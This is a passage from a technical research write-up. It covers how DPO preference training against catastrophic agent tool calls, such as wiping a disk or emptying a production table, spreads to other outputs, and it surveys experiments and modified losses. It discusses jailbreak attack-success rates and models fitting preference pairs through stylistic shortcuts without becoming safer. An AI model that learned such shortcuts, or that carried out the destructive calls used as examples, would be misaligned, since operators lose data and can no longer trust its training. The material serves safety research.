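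The results are weaker evidence of how an extremely unlikely call would behave. Qwen's solutions had an average log-probability of −1.71 per token under the 13B model, equivalent to a probability of 0.18 for each token. The figure for Baichuan2's rejected solutions was 0.39. Both are far above the 0.00001 for aiming `rm` at the root directory. Also, the 13B model's "on-policy" responses came from the 33B model, because the 13B model produced too few good solutions, so its improvement in the first row may partly reflect learning from a stronger model.

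### How far one pair's update spreads

The experiment on semantic spillover in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* varies similarity more directly. It used 64 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4o wrote a chosen response, a rejected response and an independent response. People then curated the independent response so that it differed from the other two in meaning and style. The researchers made the fourth response by swapping in synonyms and changing punctuation in the chosen response while keeping its meaning.

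The first test recorded the changes after one gradient step on a single pair, starting from the original model for each pair. These steps produced the spillover described earlier, which reached the edited copy but not the independent response. One step on all 64 pairs together lowered the probability of many of the chosen responses, even though a step on each pair alone had raised the probability of that pair's chosen response.

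The similarity term predicts the edited copies' gains. The paper's theorem on gradient steps predicts no change for a response outside the dataset, because it treats every response's probability as separately adjustable. The lack of change in the independent responses is not evidence against squeezing, because a single step is small and the declines that Ren and Sutherland saw in unrelated text built up over several epochs.

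A near-miss call is also an edited copy of the chosen call, but its edits change what the call does. If the spillover follows wording more than meaning, making the chosen call more likely would also make near-miss calls that no pair mentions more likely, such as the same deletion on a customer database. Nothing in the pair would counteract this if the rejected call were remote, whereas training against a near-miss call on "production" might also make calls with similar names less likely. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because all its edits preserved the meaning. It also included no edited copy of the rejected response, and it reports the changes only in plots.

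The losses in the batch step suggest another risk for safety data. If a team writes hundreds of pairs from a template, the pairs will have nearly identical tool syntax, so their updates may interfere with each other more than those from 64 varied chat prompts. For example, `run_shell` may appear in the chosen response of one pair and the rejected response of another.

### An experiment that would separate the two

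Neither experiment varied likelihood and similarity independently. Changing the source of a response changes its likelihood, its style and its resemblance to the other response at once. The spillover experiment did not vary likelihood.

A test on tool calls could use the four combinations in the table. For each of a few hundred requests, researchers would sample one correct call from the agent and use it as the chosen response for all four combinations. They would then write a rejected call of similar length for each combination and train a separate copy of the agent on each set. They could use the length-normalized CHES score to confirm that the sets differ in how similar the rejected calls are to the chosen ones. The calls never have to run, since DPO needs only their text.

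Likelihood is harder to vary without changing the text. One way is to briefly fine-tune a copy of the agent on the rejected calls before DPO, as Ren and Sutherland did with chat responses, so that the same near-miss call is common for the fine-tuned copy and rare for the original. Fine-tuning also alters the hidden embeddings, so the researchers would have to measure similarity again. A control copy should get the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated calls.

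The runs should stop at equal margins rather than after equal numbers of steps, because pairs saturate at different speeds. The researchers would then compare the log-probability of the chosen call, the most likely alternative at each position, and the agent's behaviour on new requests, including legitimate ones that need `rm` or the production database. If squeezing is the main cause of harm, making the same rejected call rarer should worsen behaviour on new requests even when similarity stays fixed. If similarity lowers the chosen call's probability, the near-miss sets should lower it more than the remote sets at equal likelihood. The token-level calculation allows a sharper test among near-miss calls with equal CHES scores. Training on those that omit the WHERE condition should make that condition more likely on staging, and training on those that end in CASCADE should make CASCADE less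 likely.

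## What the rejected call teaches

Training against a catastrophic call can prevent harm only if the agent would otherwise sometimes make it. Suppose an agent wipes a disk in one of every million decisions where it could do so, and DPO lowers that rate to one in a trillion. In a test of 5,000 such decisions, the original agent has a 99.5% chance of never wiping a disk, so the results would almost certainly look the same before and after DPO. But in a deployment with 10 million such decisions a day, the agent would wipe about ten disks a day before training and about one every 270 years afterwards.

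The starting probability sets an upper limit on the benefit, and the first few nats deliver nearly all of it. The table assumes that β is 0.1, that the whole margin comes from the rejected call, and that this call is the only way to do the harm:

| Fall in the call's log-probability | Share of cases prevented | Share of the starting coefficient left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 nats | 90% | 89% |
| 4.6 nats | 99% | 77% |
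| 13.8 nats | 99.9999% | 40% |
| 50 nats | Practically all | 1.3% |

The loss saturates early in a training run, but long after DPO has prevented most of the harm. When DPO has prevented 99% of the cases, the pair still drives updates at more than three quarters of its initial strength. Further updates can prevent only the remaining 1% of cases, but they can also change the agent's other behaviour.

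Those changes have a downside, which we can weigh against the benefit using invented prices. If a wiped disk costs $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of wiping it has an expected cost of $10 per decision. If an ordinary failed task costs $100, DPO would do more harm than good if it raised the failure rate by more than 10 percentage points. For the remote call, at one in ten billion, the expected cost is a tenth of a cent, so one extra failure per 100,000 tasks would cancel the benefit. Larger side effects are plausible. When Yin and colleagues used DPO to stop a model from inventing tools, its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

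### One string or every wording

The calculation so far treats the rejected string as the whole act. An agent can also empty the production table in other ways, and DPO may leave those untouched. Suppose its total rate is one in a million, divided as follows:

| Route | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM sessions` with no condition | 40% |
| `TRUNCATE`, through the same database tool | 30% |
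| `DELETE` with a condition that is always true | 20% |
| A script run through the shell tool | 10% |

The rejected call is the near-miss call, which takes the first route. The share of cases that training removes depends on which token loses probability. If training lowers only the probability of the closing quotation mark after `DELETE FROM sessions`, the first route disappears and 60% of the cases remain. The third route may become more common, because the agent now writes WHERE more often. If training lowers the probability of "production" as the database name, the first three routes all become rarer because each includes that token, and only the script remains, with 10% of the cases.

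Both tokens are improbable in the near-miss call, so DPO lowers the probability of both. Lowering the one that matters more for safety also has the larger side effect, because every legitimate query on the production database needs that token too. Lowering a token that appears only in the destructive wording is safer, but it removes only that wording.

### The optimum under Pan and colleagues' theorem

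Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss for any mixture of chosen and rejected responses. They assume that the dataset draws the two responses in each pair independently, the chosen one from a distribution π_chosen and the rejected one from π_rejected. The best policy is then

```
π(y | x)  ∝  π_ref(y | x) · [ π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x) ]^(1/β)
```

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Their proof takes the derivative of the loss with respect to every response's probability. A shorter route starts from two responses, a and b:

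1. Independent draws make a the chosen and b the rejected response with frequency π_chosen(a) · π_rejected(b). The opposite pair has frequency π_chosen(b) · π_rejected(a).
2. The loss on these two responses is lowest when σ(β · m) equals the share of pairs that prefer a. This makes β · m the logarithm of the first frequency divided by the second.
3. That logarithm splits into a term for a minus a term for b, each of the form log(π_chosen / π_rejected). Setting every response's log-ratio to 1/β times its own term therefore satisfies all pairs at once, and this gives the formula.

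The formula does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so it applies even when raters' choices do not follow from a single reward for each response. It also looks symmetric, since a response gains as much from being chosen as it loses from being rejected. The asymmetry that Pan and colleagues emphasize comes from where the probability lies in the two distributions.

In this example, one request has four possible responses. The reference model gives each the same probability, and β is 1. The two sets of rejected responses differ only in which disastrous response is more common. Because of a few labelling errors, each disastrous response makes up 1% of the chosen responses.

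| Response | Share of chosen | Share of rejected, dataset A | Share of rejected, dataset B | Optimum, A | Optimum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old sessions from staging | 60% | 20% | 20% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Ask which database the user means | 38% | 20% | 20% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Wipe the disk | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Drop a production table | 1% | 10% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The datasets differ in 40% of their rejected responses, but the optimal policies differ by only 1.6 percentage points. This is because a response that is rare among the chosen ones has a small ratio of chosen to rejected frequency, whether it makes up 10% or 50% of the rejected ones. Lowering β to 0.1 raises every ratio to the tenth power, which leaves both disastrous responses with practically no probability under either dataset.

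Changing the rejected shares of the two common responses has a much larger effect. If deletion from staging makes up 10% of the rejected responses instead of 20%, and the question makes up 30%, the optimum for dataset A becomes 81% and 17%. The rejected shares therefore matter most for common, good answers and least for responses as rare as catastrophic calls should be.

So adding catastrophic calls to an ordinary dataset would not change which ordinary response the ideal policy prefers. Suppose a trainer replaces half of the rejected responses, taken evenly, with catastrophic calls. This halves each ordinary response's share of the rejected side, so its ratio doubles (or grows by a factor of 2^(1/β) after the exponent). The factor is the same for every ordinary response, so it cancels in the rescaling. In this idealized setting, the only effect is that the catastrophic calls lose whatever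 probability the reference model gave them, without the side effects described in the earlier sections.

### When the chosen and rejected responses do not overlap

The ratio requires some overlap between the chosen and rejected distributions. Safety pairs usually have none, since no careful trainer would label a disk wipe as chosen. The ratio is zero for a response that appears only as rejected, so the optimum gives that response no probability at any β. If a response appears only as chosen, its ratio is infinite and the loss has no minimum, as with the one-sided preferences that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues studied.

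A prompt with a single pair has both problems. The formula also gives zero divided by zero for every response outside the pair, so it doesn't determine whether the agent should delete with TRUNCATE, ask a question or do nothing. Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt, so the formula describes what DPO would do with unlimited data and many different responses to each request.

Another theorem in the same paper predicts that a gradient step does not change the probability of a response absent from the data. The theorem in the study of semantic spillover predicts the same. Taken literally, this means that rejecting one wording of a destructive call would never affect any other wording. But both theorems leave out the parameters that responses share in a real network, and any protection against unseen wordings has to come through those parameters.

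### Experiments that vary the rejected side

Pan and colleagues tested the asymmetry on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected five responses to each prompt and used a separate reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one group of runs they always used the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one, and in another they always used the worst response as rejected and varied the chosen one.

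The table gives the results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
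| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, changing the rejected response moved the score by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. With a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the corresponding ranges were 1.7 and 5.7 points. In another experiment, keeping the chosen responses identical and swapping the rejected ones to widen the quality gap raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.8 and 1.4 points in two comparisons. Using better chosen responses with about the same gap raised it by 7.1 and 8.7 points.

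The asymmetry is weaker on the other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a worse rejected response helped more than a better chosen one. The model trained on high against worst scored 61.3, while the one trained on best against high scored 58.7. The AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU scores in the table also rise steadily as the rejected response gets worse, although Pan and colleagues describe no consistent trend across their results as a whole. In these runs, the rejected response matters less than the chosen one, but its effect is not negligible.

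Ordinary fine-tuning on only the best UltraFeedback responses brought the model to 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.1 on TruthfulQA. It produced about 97% of the gain from DPO on best against worst on AlpacaEval 2, but only two thirds of the gain on TruthfulQA. MMLU fell slightly to 61.6. Part of the gaps between fine-tuning and DPO may come from other differences between the two training methods, not from the rejected responses.

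Fine-tuning on the chosen responses was a natural comparison because the paper also shows that DPO with a small β is almost the same as this fine-tuning when the current policy supplies the rejected responses. The average gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own samples is zero, so the updates against the rejected responses cancel as long as all pairs have nearly the same coefficient. An experiment that drew the rejected responses from the current policy scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from fine-tuning.

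A catastrophic call written by a safety team, by contrast, is not a sample from the policy, so the pushes against it do not cancel, and it can have a large effect on the parameters without improving the agent. The experiments don't show what that effect would be, because even the worst responses in UltraFeedback are ordinary chat answers. The benchmarks also don't measure how often a model commits a rare act, so a rejected response could make such an act a thousand times rarer without changing any score in the table.

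### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

A model can also satisfy the loss by learning some incidental difference between the two responses. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in safety training. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then ran DPO on 10,000 safety prompts with responses from different sources. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety test set. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

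| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success across six models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | Model's own | 30–66% | 54% |
| Written by a larger open model | Model's own | 33–69% | 55% |
| Best of a pool from 11 models | Worst of the same pool | 4–39% | 22% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 1–29% | 14% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the last two rows. In the first row, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps. When both responses in a pair came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and stayed relatively high. The pairs whose loss fell quickly produced much less safe models.

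Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily the pairs could be told apart. They trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, and it separated the GPT-4o pairs with almost no overlap. A model can fit such pairs by writing more like GPT-4o, without necessarily becoming safer. Pairs that the classifier could hardly separate also gave worse results than moderately separable pairs, possibly because their responses differed too little in safety.

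The researchers then looked for the feature that revealed which response was preferred, using pairs of human-chosen responses and the model's own. Attack success was 51% with no controls, 49% after they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equally relevant responses. None of these features explains the failure, so a shortcut based on style remains a hypothesis.

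Better labels may also explain much of the improvement. In the first two rows, a response was labeled as chosen because of its source, whether or not it was safer than the rejected one. In the last two rows, a reward model chose the response. Letting the reward model choose among responses from the pool of 11 models, which includes GPT-4o, removed about 80% of the difference between the first row and the last. The two explanations are hard to separate because using a reward model also weakens the link between a response's source and its label.

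With 100 requests per model, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough for the main comparison. A larger limitation is that the paper's table of safety results has no row for the models before DPO, so it's unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

For catastrophic tool calls, the rejected response is the off-policy one. In the worst rows, the chosen response was off-policy, and the rejected responses were ones the model would write. In both cases, the responses are easy to tell apart, and tool calls are an extreme case. If every rejected call in a dataset uses the shell and every chosen one uses SQL, the tool's name separates them perfectly. The agent can then reduce the loss by avoiding the shell, and the loss would not show that it had learned nothing about destruction.

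### Tool calls against a fixed refusal

*MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) came closer to the case of catastrophic tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The paper's training set contained 1,035 malicious requests worded to sound routine and 1,035 ordinary ones, which yielded 4,410 preference pairs. For a malicious request, the chosen response was a fixed refusal message, and the rejected one was the series of tool commands that would carry out the request. For an ordinary request, the chosen response used the right tool and the rejected one used the opposite tool, such as one that writes a file when the user wanted to read it.

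Halloran tested eight models on 115 new malicious requests and sampled ten responses to each. Under the strict measure, a request counts as refused only if the model refuses it all ten times. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, went from 23.8% before DPO to 34% afterwards, so it still failed on about two thirds of the requests.

The paper gives an average strict refusal rate of 6.7% after DPO, which conflicts with its other figures. The average was 8.5% before training, and DPO supposedly improved it by 87%. Two models reached 34% and 23.9%, so the average over eight models would be 7.2% even if the other six scored zero. The individual results support the conclusion that DPO helped only a little, but the average is unreliable.

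The strict measure can also make a model look worse than it usually behaves. A model that refused every request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would score only 35%. A later paper on the same data, Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports the plain share of refusals for five models:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Examples in the prompt, no DPO |
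|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 32% | 45% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 43% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15% | 31% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 64% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's overall refusal rate of 43% rules out the favourable reading of its strict score. If both papers tested the same trained model, it refused about a third of the requests every time and the rest only about 14% of the time.

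These results are weaker evidence about extremely rare acts than the subject of the data suggests. Before DPO, none of the five models refused more than 35% of the time, so they normally complied with such requests. The exact commands may still have been improbable, since GPT-4o wrote them. A trainer who assumed that the models would almost never comply would have been wrong, as with Plaut's agents and the invented tools of Yin and colleagues.

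The refusal rate also doesn't measure how DPO changed the probability of the rejected commands. A response counts as a refusal or as compliance based on its text, so a model that offers to help without issuing those commands has not refused. DPO could have made every rejected command practically impossible while leaving the models willing to help in other words. In one of Halloran's examples, a model trained with DPO still agreed to a suspicious request and asked the user for more information.

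A longer run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fits that possibility. The loss converged within the original 15 passes over the data, and training for 90 passes did not significantly improve strict refusals any further. Presumably the margin had become large enough to shrink the coefficient while the model's behaviour on new requests had barely changed. The training method may also have contributed, because Halloran updated only small matrices added to each model, at a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

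The last column of the table shows that the training data contained more useful information than DPO extracted. In that setup, the software finds training examples similar to the current request and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred ones and avoid the rejected ones. Refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose to 95% without any change to its parameters. Using relevant examples in the prompt is easier than learning from them in advance, but the result makes it unlikely that uninformative pairs alone caused the weak results after DPO.

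In Halloran's 2025 tests, all the models still accepted nearly all of the 171 ordinary requests after DPO. The predicted spread of refusals to legitimate work did not appear, perhaps because half of the training requests were ordinary ones with a tool call as the chosen response. DPO may also have changed the models too little for this side effect to show.

Yin and colleagues had more success when the rejected behavior was common. DPO reduced invented tools when no tool was available, and it cut the error rate from 100% to 71.4% when the only available tool was irrelevant. An instruction in the prompt had lowered that rate only to 98.9%. These results suggest that DPO can make a frequent mistake considerably rarer on new requests. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Halloran trained a model on the chosen responses alone, so their results can't show how much of the change came from the rejected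 responses.

### The case for training on such pairs

An agent with an average rate of one in a million may have a much higher chance on a few requests and almost none on the rest. Suppose that one request in 100,000 puts the agent in a confusing situation, such as a production database with "test" in its name, and that it deletes the data 10% of the time there. On all other requests, the probability is practically zero. The average is still one in a million, but almost all the harm comes from the confusing situations.

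A pair built on an ordinary prompt then trains the agent where it was already safe, so it helps only if the effect carries over to the confusing situations. If the destructive option's logit falls by 3 relative to the alternatives in those situations, its probability drops from 10% to 0.55%, and the average rate falls 18-fold. By the earlier calculation for `rm`, a fall of 3 requires between a fifth and a third of the original push to carry over.

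The same share of the push would make the agent stop using `rm` on most legitimate requests. Whether the benefit outweighs this harm depends on how the model represents the situations. If it represents wiping a disk and emptying a production table similarly, and deleting an old build directory differently, the push carries over to other destructive acts. If it mainly represents the tool and the command, the push carries over to harmless uses of that command instead. Larger and more capable models may well separate destructive acts from harmless ones more sharply, although none of the studies here tested this for destructive calls.

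Razin and colleagues avoided the drop in refusals on chat models by using off-policy refusal pairs, but their results don't separate the effect of rejecting harmful answers from the effect of training on refusals.

A very low probability could also protect against later changes. Suppose a misleading document in the agent's context, or a later round of fine-tuning, raises the log-odds of a destructive call by 10. A call that started at one in a million then has a probability of about 2%, while one that started at one in a trillion is still at about two in 100 million. That protection would justify pushing the probability far below the level that matters on ordinary requests. But this assumes that the decrease from preference training and the later increase add up. An unusual context might instead lead the model to use different internal features that the training didn't affect, and the low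 probability on ordinary requests would then offer no protection.

### Tests that would show learning

The most informative comparison is between the DPO agent and an agent trained only on the chosen responses, with the same prompts and about as many updates. If both handle new requests equally well, the rejected calls had no effect that the test could detect. A third agent could be trained with DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with rejected calls that are equally improbable but harmless, such as a request for the weather on Mars. This training would also make improbable text even less likely, so if the agent trained with catastrophic rejected calls does better than the third agent, the difference must come from the content of those calls.

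To test whether DPO made the destructive act less likely or only the exact string in the rejected call, researchers could write several other versions of each destructive call, such as emptying the production table with TRUNCATE, and leave them out of training. They would then compare the log-probability of these versions before and after DPO. Because DPO can make nearly all unusual text less likely, as in Mouiche and Bahi's run, each version also needs a harmless counterpart with the same starting probability. If the destructive versions lost 12 nats and the harmless ones lost 11, only the difference of 1 nat would be evidence that the agent had learned to avoid the act.

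Testing the agent on new tools would be harder. An agent trained on database and shell commands could be given a cloud storage tool not seen in training, with one function to archive a folder and another to delete it permanently. If DPO taught the agent something about destruction, permanent deletion should become less likely than archiving on requests where either might seem plausible. If the agent learned only to avoid `rm`, the two should keep roughly their original odds. The test should include requests where permanent deletion is the right choice, because otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would get a perfect score.

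These calls are so rare that all of this is difficult to observe in normal runs. Researchers can instead write the opening of the call themselves and let the model continue. With the invented probabilities for the remote call, an agent that starts just after `rm` causes the disaster once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in ten billion. They can also measure the probability of a fixed string without sampling, by reading the probability of each next token.

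Sampling is still necessary when an act can be worded in many ways. If the agent is forced to start with a particular opening and completes it with a destructive command 1 time in 100, 10,000 samples would contain about 100 cases, and a tenfold reduction would be easy to see. The software must intercept the commands so that none of them runs. Multiplying the measured rate by the probability of the opening gives the amount that opening adds to the agent's overall rate, though other openings may lead to the same act.

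Forcing the opening also shows where the training took effect. Suppose the whole call has become a million times less likely, but after `run_shell` and `rm` the agent targets the root directory as often as before. Then DPO has only taught it to avoid the opening. An instruction in a file, an earlier mistake or a legitimate need to use `rm` could still lead the agent to write that opening, and it would then be no safer than before training.

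## Changes to the loss

Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss that leave the preference pairs unchanged. In the formulas below, r_c and r_r are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so plain DPO's margin is m = r_c − r_r. An agent that already makes the chosen call half the time can raise r_c by at most 0.7 nats. For such an agent, the choice of loss mainly affects how far r_r falls and whether r_c falls with it. The calculations use β = 0.1 unless noted otherwise.

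### Holding up the chosen response

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, who linked displacement to pairs that differ by a few edits, proposed DPO-Positive in the same paper. It adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

```
L = −log σ( β · [ r_c − r_r − λ · max(0, −r_c) ] )
```

While r_c is zero or positive, this loss is the same as plain DPO, and it pushes just as strongly on a nearly impossible call. Once r_c is negative, the gradient of the chosen response is multiplied by 1 + λ. With λ = 5, the chosen response keeps losing probability only if the dot product g_c · g_r exceeds 6|g_c|², compared with |g_c|² in plain DPO. But if the rejected gradient is 100 times as long as the chosen one, this happens whenever the cosine between them exceeds 0.06.

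Cho and colleagues object that a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-probability still outweighs the penalty. Suppose the chosen call loses 2 nats of log-probability and the remote call loses 50. With λ = 5, the expression in square brackets is −2 + 50 − 10 = 38. The coefficient is then about 4% of its starting value, so the chosen call has little chance to recover.

A simpler remedy adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

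```
L = −log σ( β · m ) − α · log π(y_c | x)
```

With the supervised term, weighted by α, the coefficient on the chosen gradient becomes β · σ(−β · m) + α, while the rejected gradient keeps the DPO coefficient alone. With α = 1, the chosen coefficient is 1.05 at the first step and the rejected coefficient is 0.05. Because α stays constant, the agent can keep learning to write the WHERE condition long after the rejected call has driven the DPO coefficient close to zero. The DPO term still lowers the probability of the rejected call, and the squeezing continues at positions that only this call reaches.

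Cho and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on α. In their maps of the loss, values of 0.01 and 0.1 behaved like plain DPO, 1 worked as intended, and 10 drew the policy far from the reference model. They also warn of overfitting, because the supervised term comes to dominate as the DPO coefficient shrinks. This matters most when another model wrote the chosen responses, since the agent then keeps learning that model's wording.

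A supervised term prevented the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues had seen, but filtering raised refusals more, even though it kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. This is plausibly because the supervised term offsets the harmful effect only on the chosen refusal, whereas filtering removes the pairs that cause it. This is the only experiment on modified losses described here that measured safety behaviour, and none of those experiments used tool calls.

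### A finite target for the margin

IPO, the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed because DPO's ideal margin can be infinite, replaces the logistic function with a square:

```
L = ( m − 1/(2β) )²
```

The target is 5 nats at β = 0.1, however improbable the rejected call was initially. If the whole margin comes from the rejected call, its probability falls by a factor of about 150. The near-miss call goes from one in 20,000 to one in 3 million, and the remote call from one in ten billion to about one in 1.5 trillion. In both cases, the model makes the call 99.3% less often. Past 5 nats, the gradient reverses and raises the call's probability again.

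A small target also limits the squeezing. If three improbable tokens share the drop in log-probability equally, each loses 1.7 nats instead of 17. In the earlier `rm -rf` example, the probability of `tmp/` then falls from 0.20 to about 0.13 instead of to one in ten thousand.

This protection weakens as β shrinks, and at β = 0.01 the target difference between the two log-ratios is 50 nats. IPO also bounds only that difference, so the chosen response's log-probability can fall by 10 nats while the rejected one's falls by 15. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO in their one-prompt experiments.

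Cal-DPO, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each response its own target. Mouiche and Bahi write the loss as

```
L = −log σ( β · m ) + ( r_c − 1/(2β) )² + ( r_r + 1/(2β) )²
```

At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's targets are +5 nats for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. The rejected call therefore stops at about the same place as under IPO, but no longer has to fall further when the chosen response falls. A chosen call that starts at a probability of 0.5 cannot reach its target. Even if its probability rose to nearly 1, the squared term would still push it upward with a coefficient of 8.6, while DPO's own coefficient never exceeds 0.1 at a positive or zero margin. On such pairs, Cal-DPO in effect includes a heavily weighted supervised term that never reaches zero.

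### Limiting the rejected term

Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy and the reference model. With t = π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x), the loss is

```
L = −log σ( β · [ r_c − log( λ · t + 1 − λ ) ] )
```

At λ = 0.5, the logarithm can't go below −0.69, so even a rejected call with zero probability adds only 0.69 nats to the margin. The push on that call is the shared coefficient times λt / (λt + 1 − λ). This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when the call is ten times less likely than at the start, and to 0.01 when it is a hundred times less likely. As in plain DPO, the formula doesn't depend on the starting probability, so it is the same for near-miss and remote calls.

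The rejected call can no longer saturate the pair, so the loss keeps raising the chosen call's probability with nearly full strength. If the chosen call starts at a probability of 0.5, the bracketed term can reach at most 1.39, which leaves the coefficient at no less than 93% of its starting value.

Cho and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the best policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1. They also prove a lower bound on that probability during training. If the policy starts at the reference model and every step lowers the loss, the ratio of the chosen probability to the mixture can't fall below its starting value. The mixture is at least 1 − λ times the rejected response's original probability, so the chosen response's probability stays at least 1 − λ times its original value. With λ = 0.5, a chosen call that starts with a probability of 0.5 stays above 0.25. The guarantee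 doesn't extend to a dataset with many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

Several other methods multiply the rejected log-ratio by a weight w between 0 and 1:

```
L = −log σ( β · [ r_c − w · r_r ] )
```

DPO-Shift (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same w for all pairs and sets it by a schedule during training. It therefore weakens the push against a common mistake as much as the push against a call the agent would never make.

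*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets w to the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, with both scores on a scale of length 1. This protects near-ties, such as two correct answers to an arithmetic problem that scored 0.95 and 0.91. Plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. MaPPO still lowered the log-probability of the rejected answer from −43.4 to −321.1. The weight for this pair was only 0.04, so most of that drop presumably came from other pairs in the dataset.

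A disk wipe should score near the bottom of the scale, which makes w close to 1 and MaPPO almost identical to DPO. But for the near-miss call, a reward model with little database knowledge could give two similar SQL queries similar scores, and MaPPO would then train only weakly against emptying the production table. Lan and colleagues report gains on three chat benchmarks, including a rise from 18.2 to 30.6 on AlpacaEval 2 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

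*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes w at each step from a target that grows with the combined length of the two responses. Below the target, w is 1. Above it, w shrinks to keep the expression at the target, reaching zero if the chosen response meets the target alone. For example, if the target is 7 nats and the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed, w is 0.5 when the rejected call's log-probability has fallen by 14 nats and 0.1 when it has fallen by 70.

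This helps only if the target is small. The paper's example value, 0.1 per token on the scale of β times the log-ratio, equals 70 nats for two responses with 70 tokens in total. At that margin, plain DPO's coefficient has already fallen by 99.8% from its starting value. Huang and colleagues tested ACPO on models that answer questions about images, where it was generally better than DPO and IPO at avoiding invented details.

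### A different penalty for moving away

Pipano and colleagues change the objective behind DPO. The standard objective charges t · log t when a response's probability changes by a factor t. They allow other functions f(t), which lead to the loss

```
L = −log σ( β · [ f′(t_c) − f′(t_r) ] )
```

Here f′ is the slope of f, and t_c and t_r are the factors for the two responses. With f = t · log t, the loss is plain DPO. Earlier work required f to be convex (bowl-shaped). Pipano and colleagues show that for smooth functions whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation needs only that this limit be minus infinity. The best policy then gives every response a nonzero probability.

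Their other condition, which concerns displacement, is that f must have its minimum at 1 or above. The drop to 37% described earlier comes from the point where t · log t is lowest. With another f, the limit is wherever that f is lowest, so a minimum below 1 would allow a similar drop. The proof shows that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

SquaredPO, their proposed loss, uses f = (log t)² / 2, which has its minimum at exactly 1:

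```
L = −log σ( β · [ r_c / t_c − r_r / t_r ] )
```

Dividing by t works like raising β for a response that has lost probability. On a nearly impossible call, this makes the pair saturate very early. If only the rejected call moves, the push on it first grows to about eight times its starting strength. By the time the call has lost 3 nats, enough to prevent 95% of the cases, the coefficient on the chosen response is below 1% of its starting value. At 4 nats, both pushes have practically stopped. SquaredPO should therefore cause little squeezing, but the agent would also learn less about the WHERE condition than with plain DPO.

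In the main experiment, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts with β at 0.01. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass over the data and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. χPO, an existing variant whose f has its minimum at 0.57, ended at 48.3%, so the final ranking matched the order predicted from the location of each method's minimum.

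Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. But SquaredPO's win rate was near 51%, so it hardly improved on the untrained model, and some of its stability may come from changing the model little.

### How Gate-DPO works

Gate-DPO also puts a weight on the rejected log-ratio, and it is the method aimed most directly at rejected responses that are already improbable. Mouiche and Bahi argue that pushing such a response down further adds little preference learning and can squeeze other plausible outputs. Their weight is a gate g that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

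```
L = −log σ( β · [ r_c − g · r_r ] )

g = σ( k · [ s − τ ] )
```

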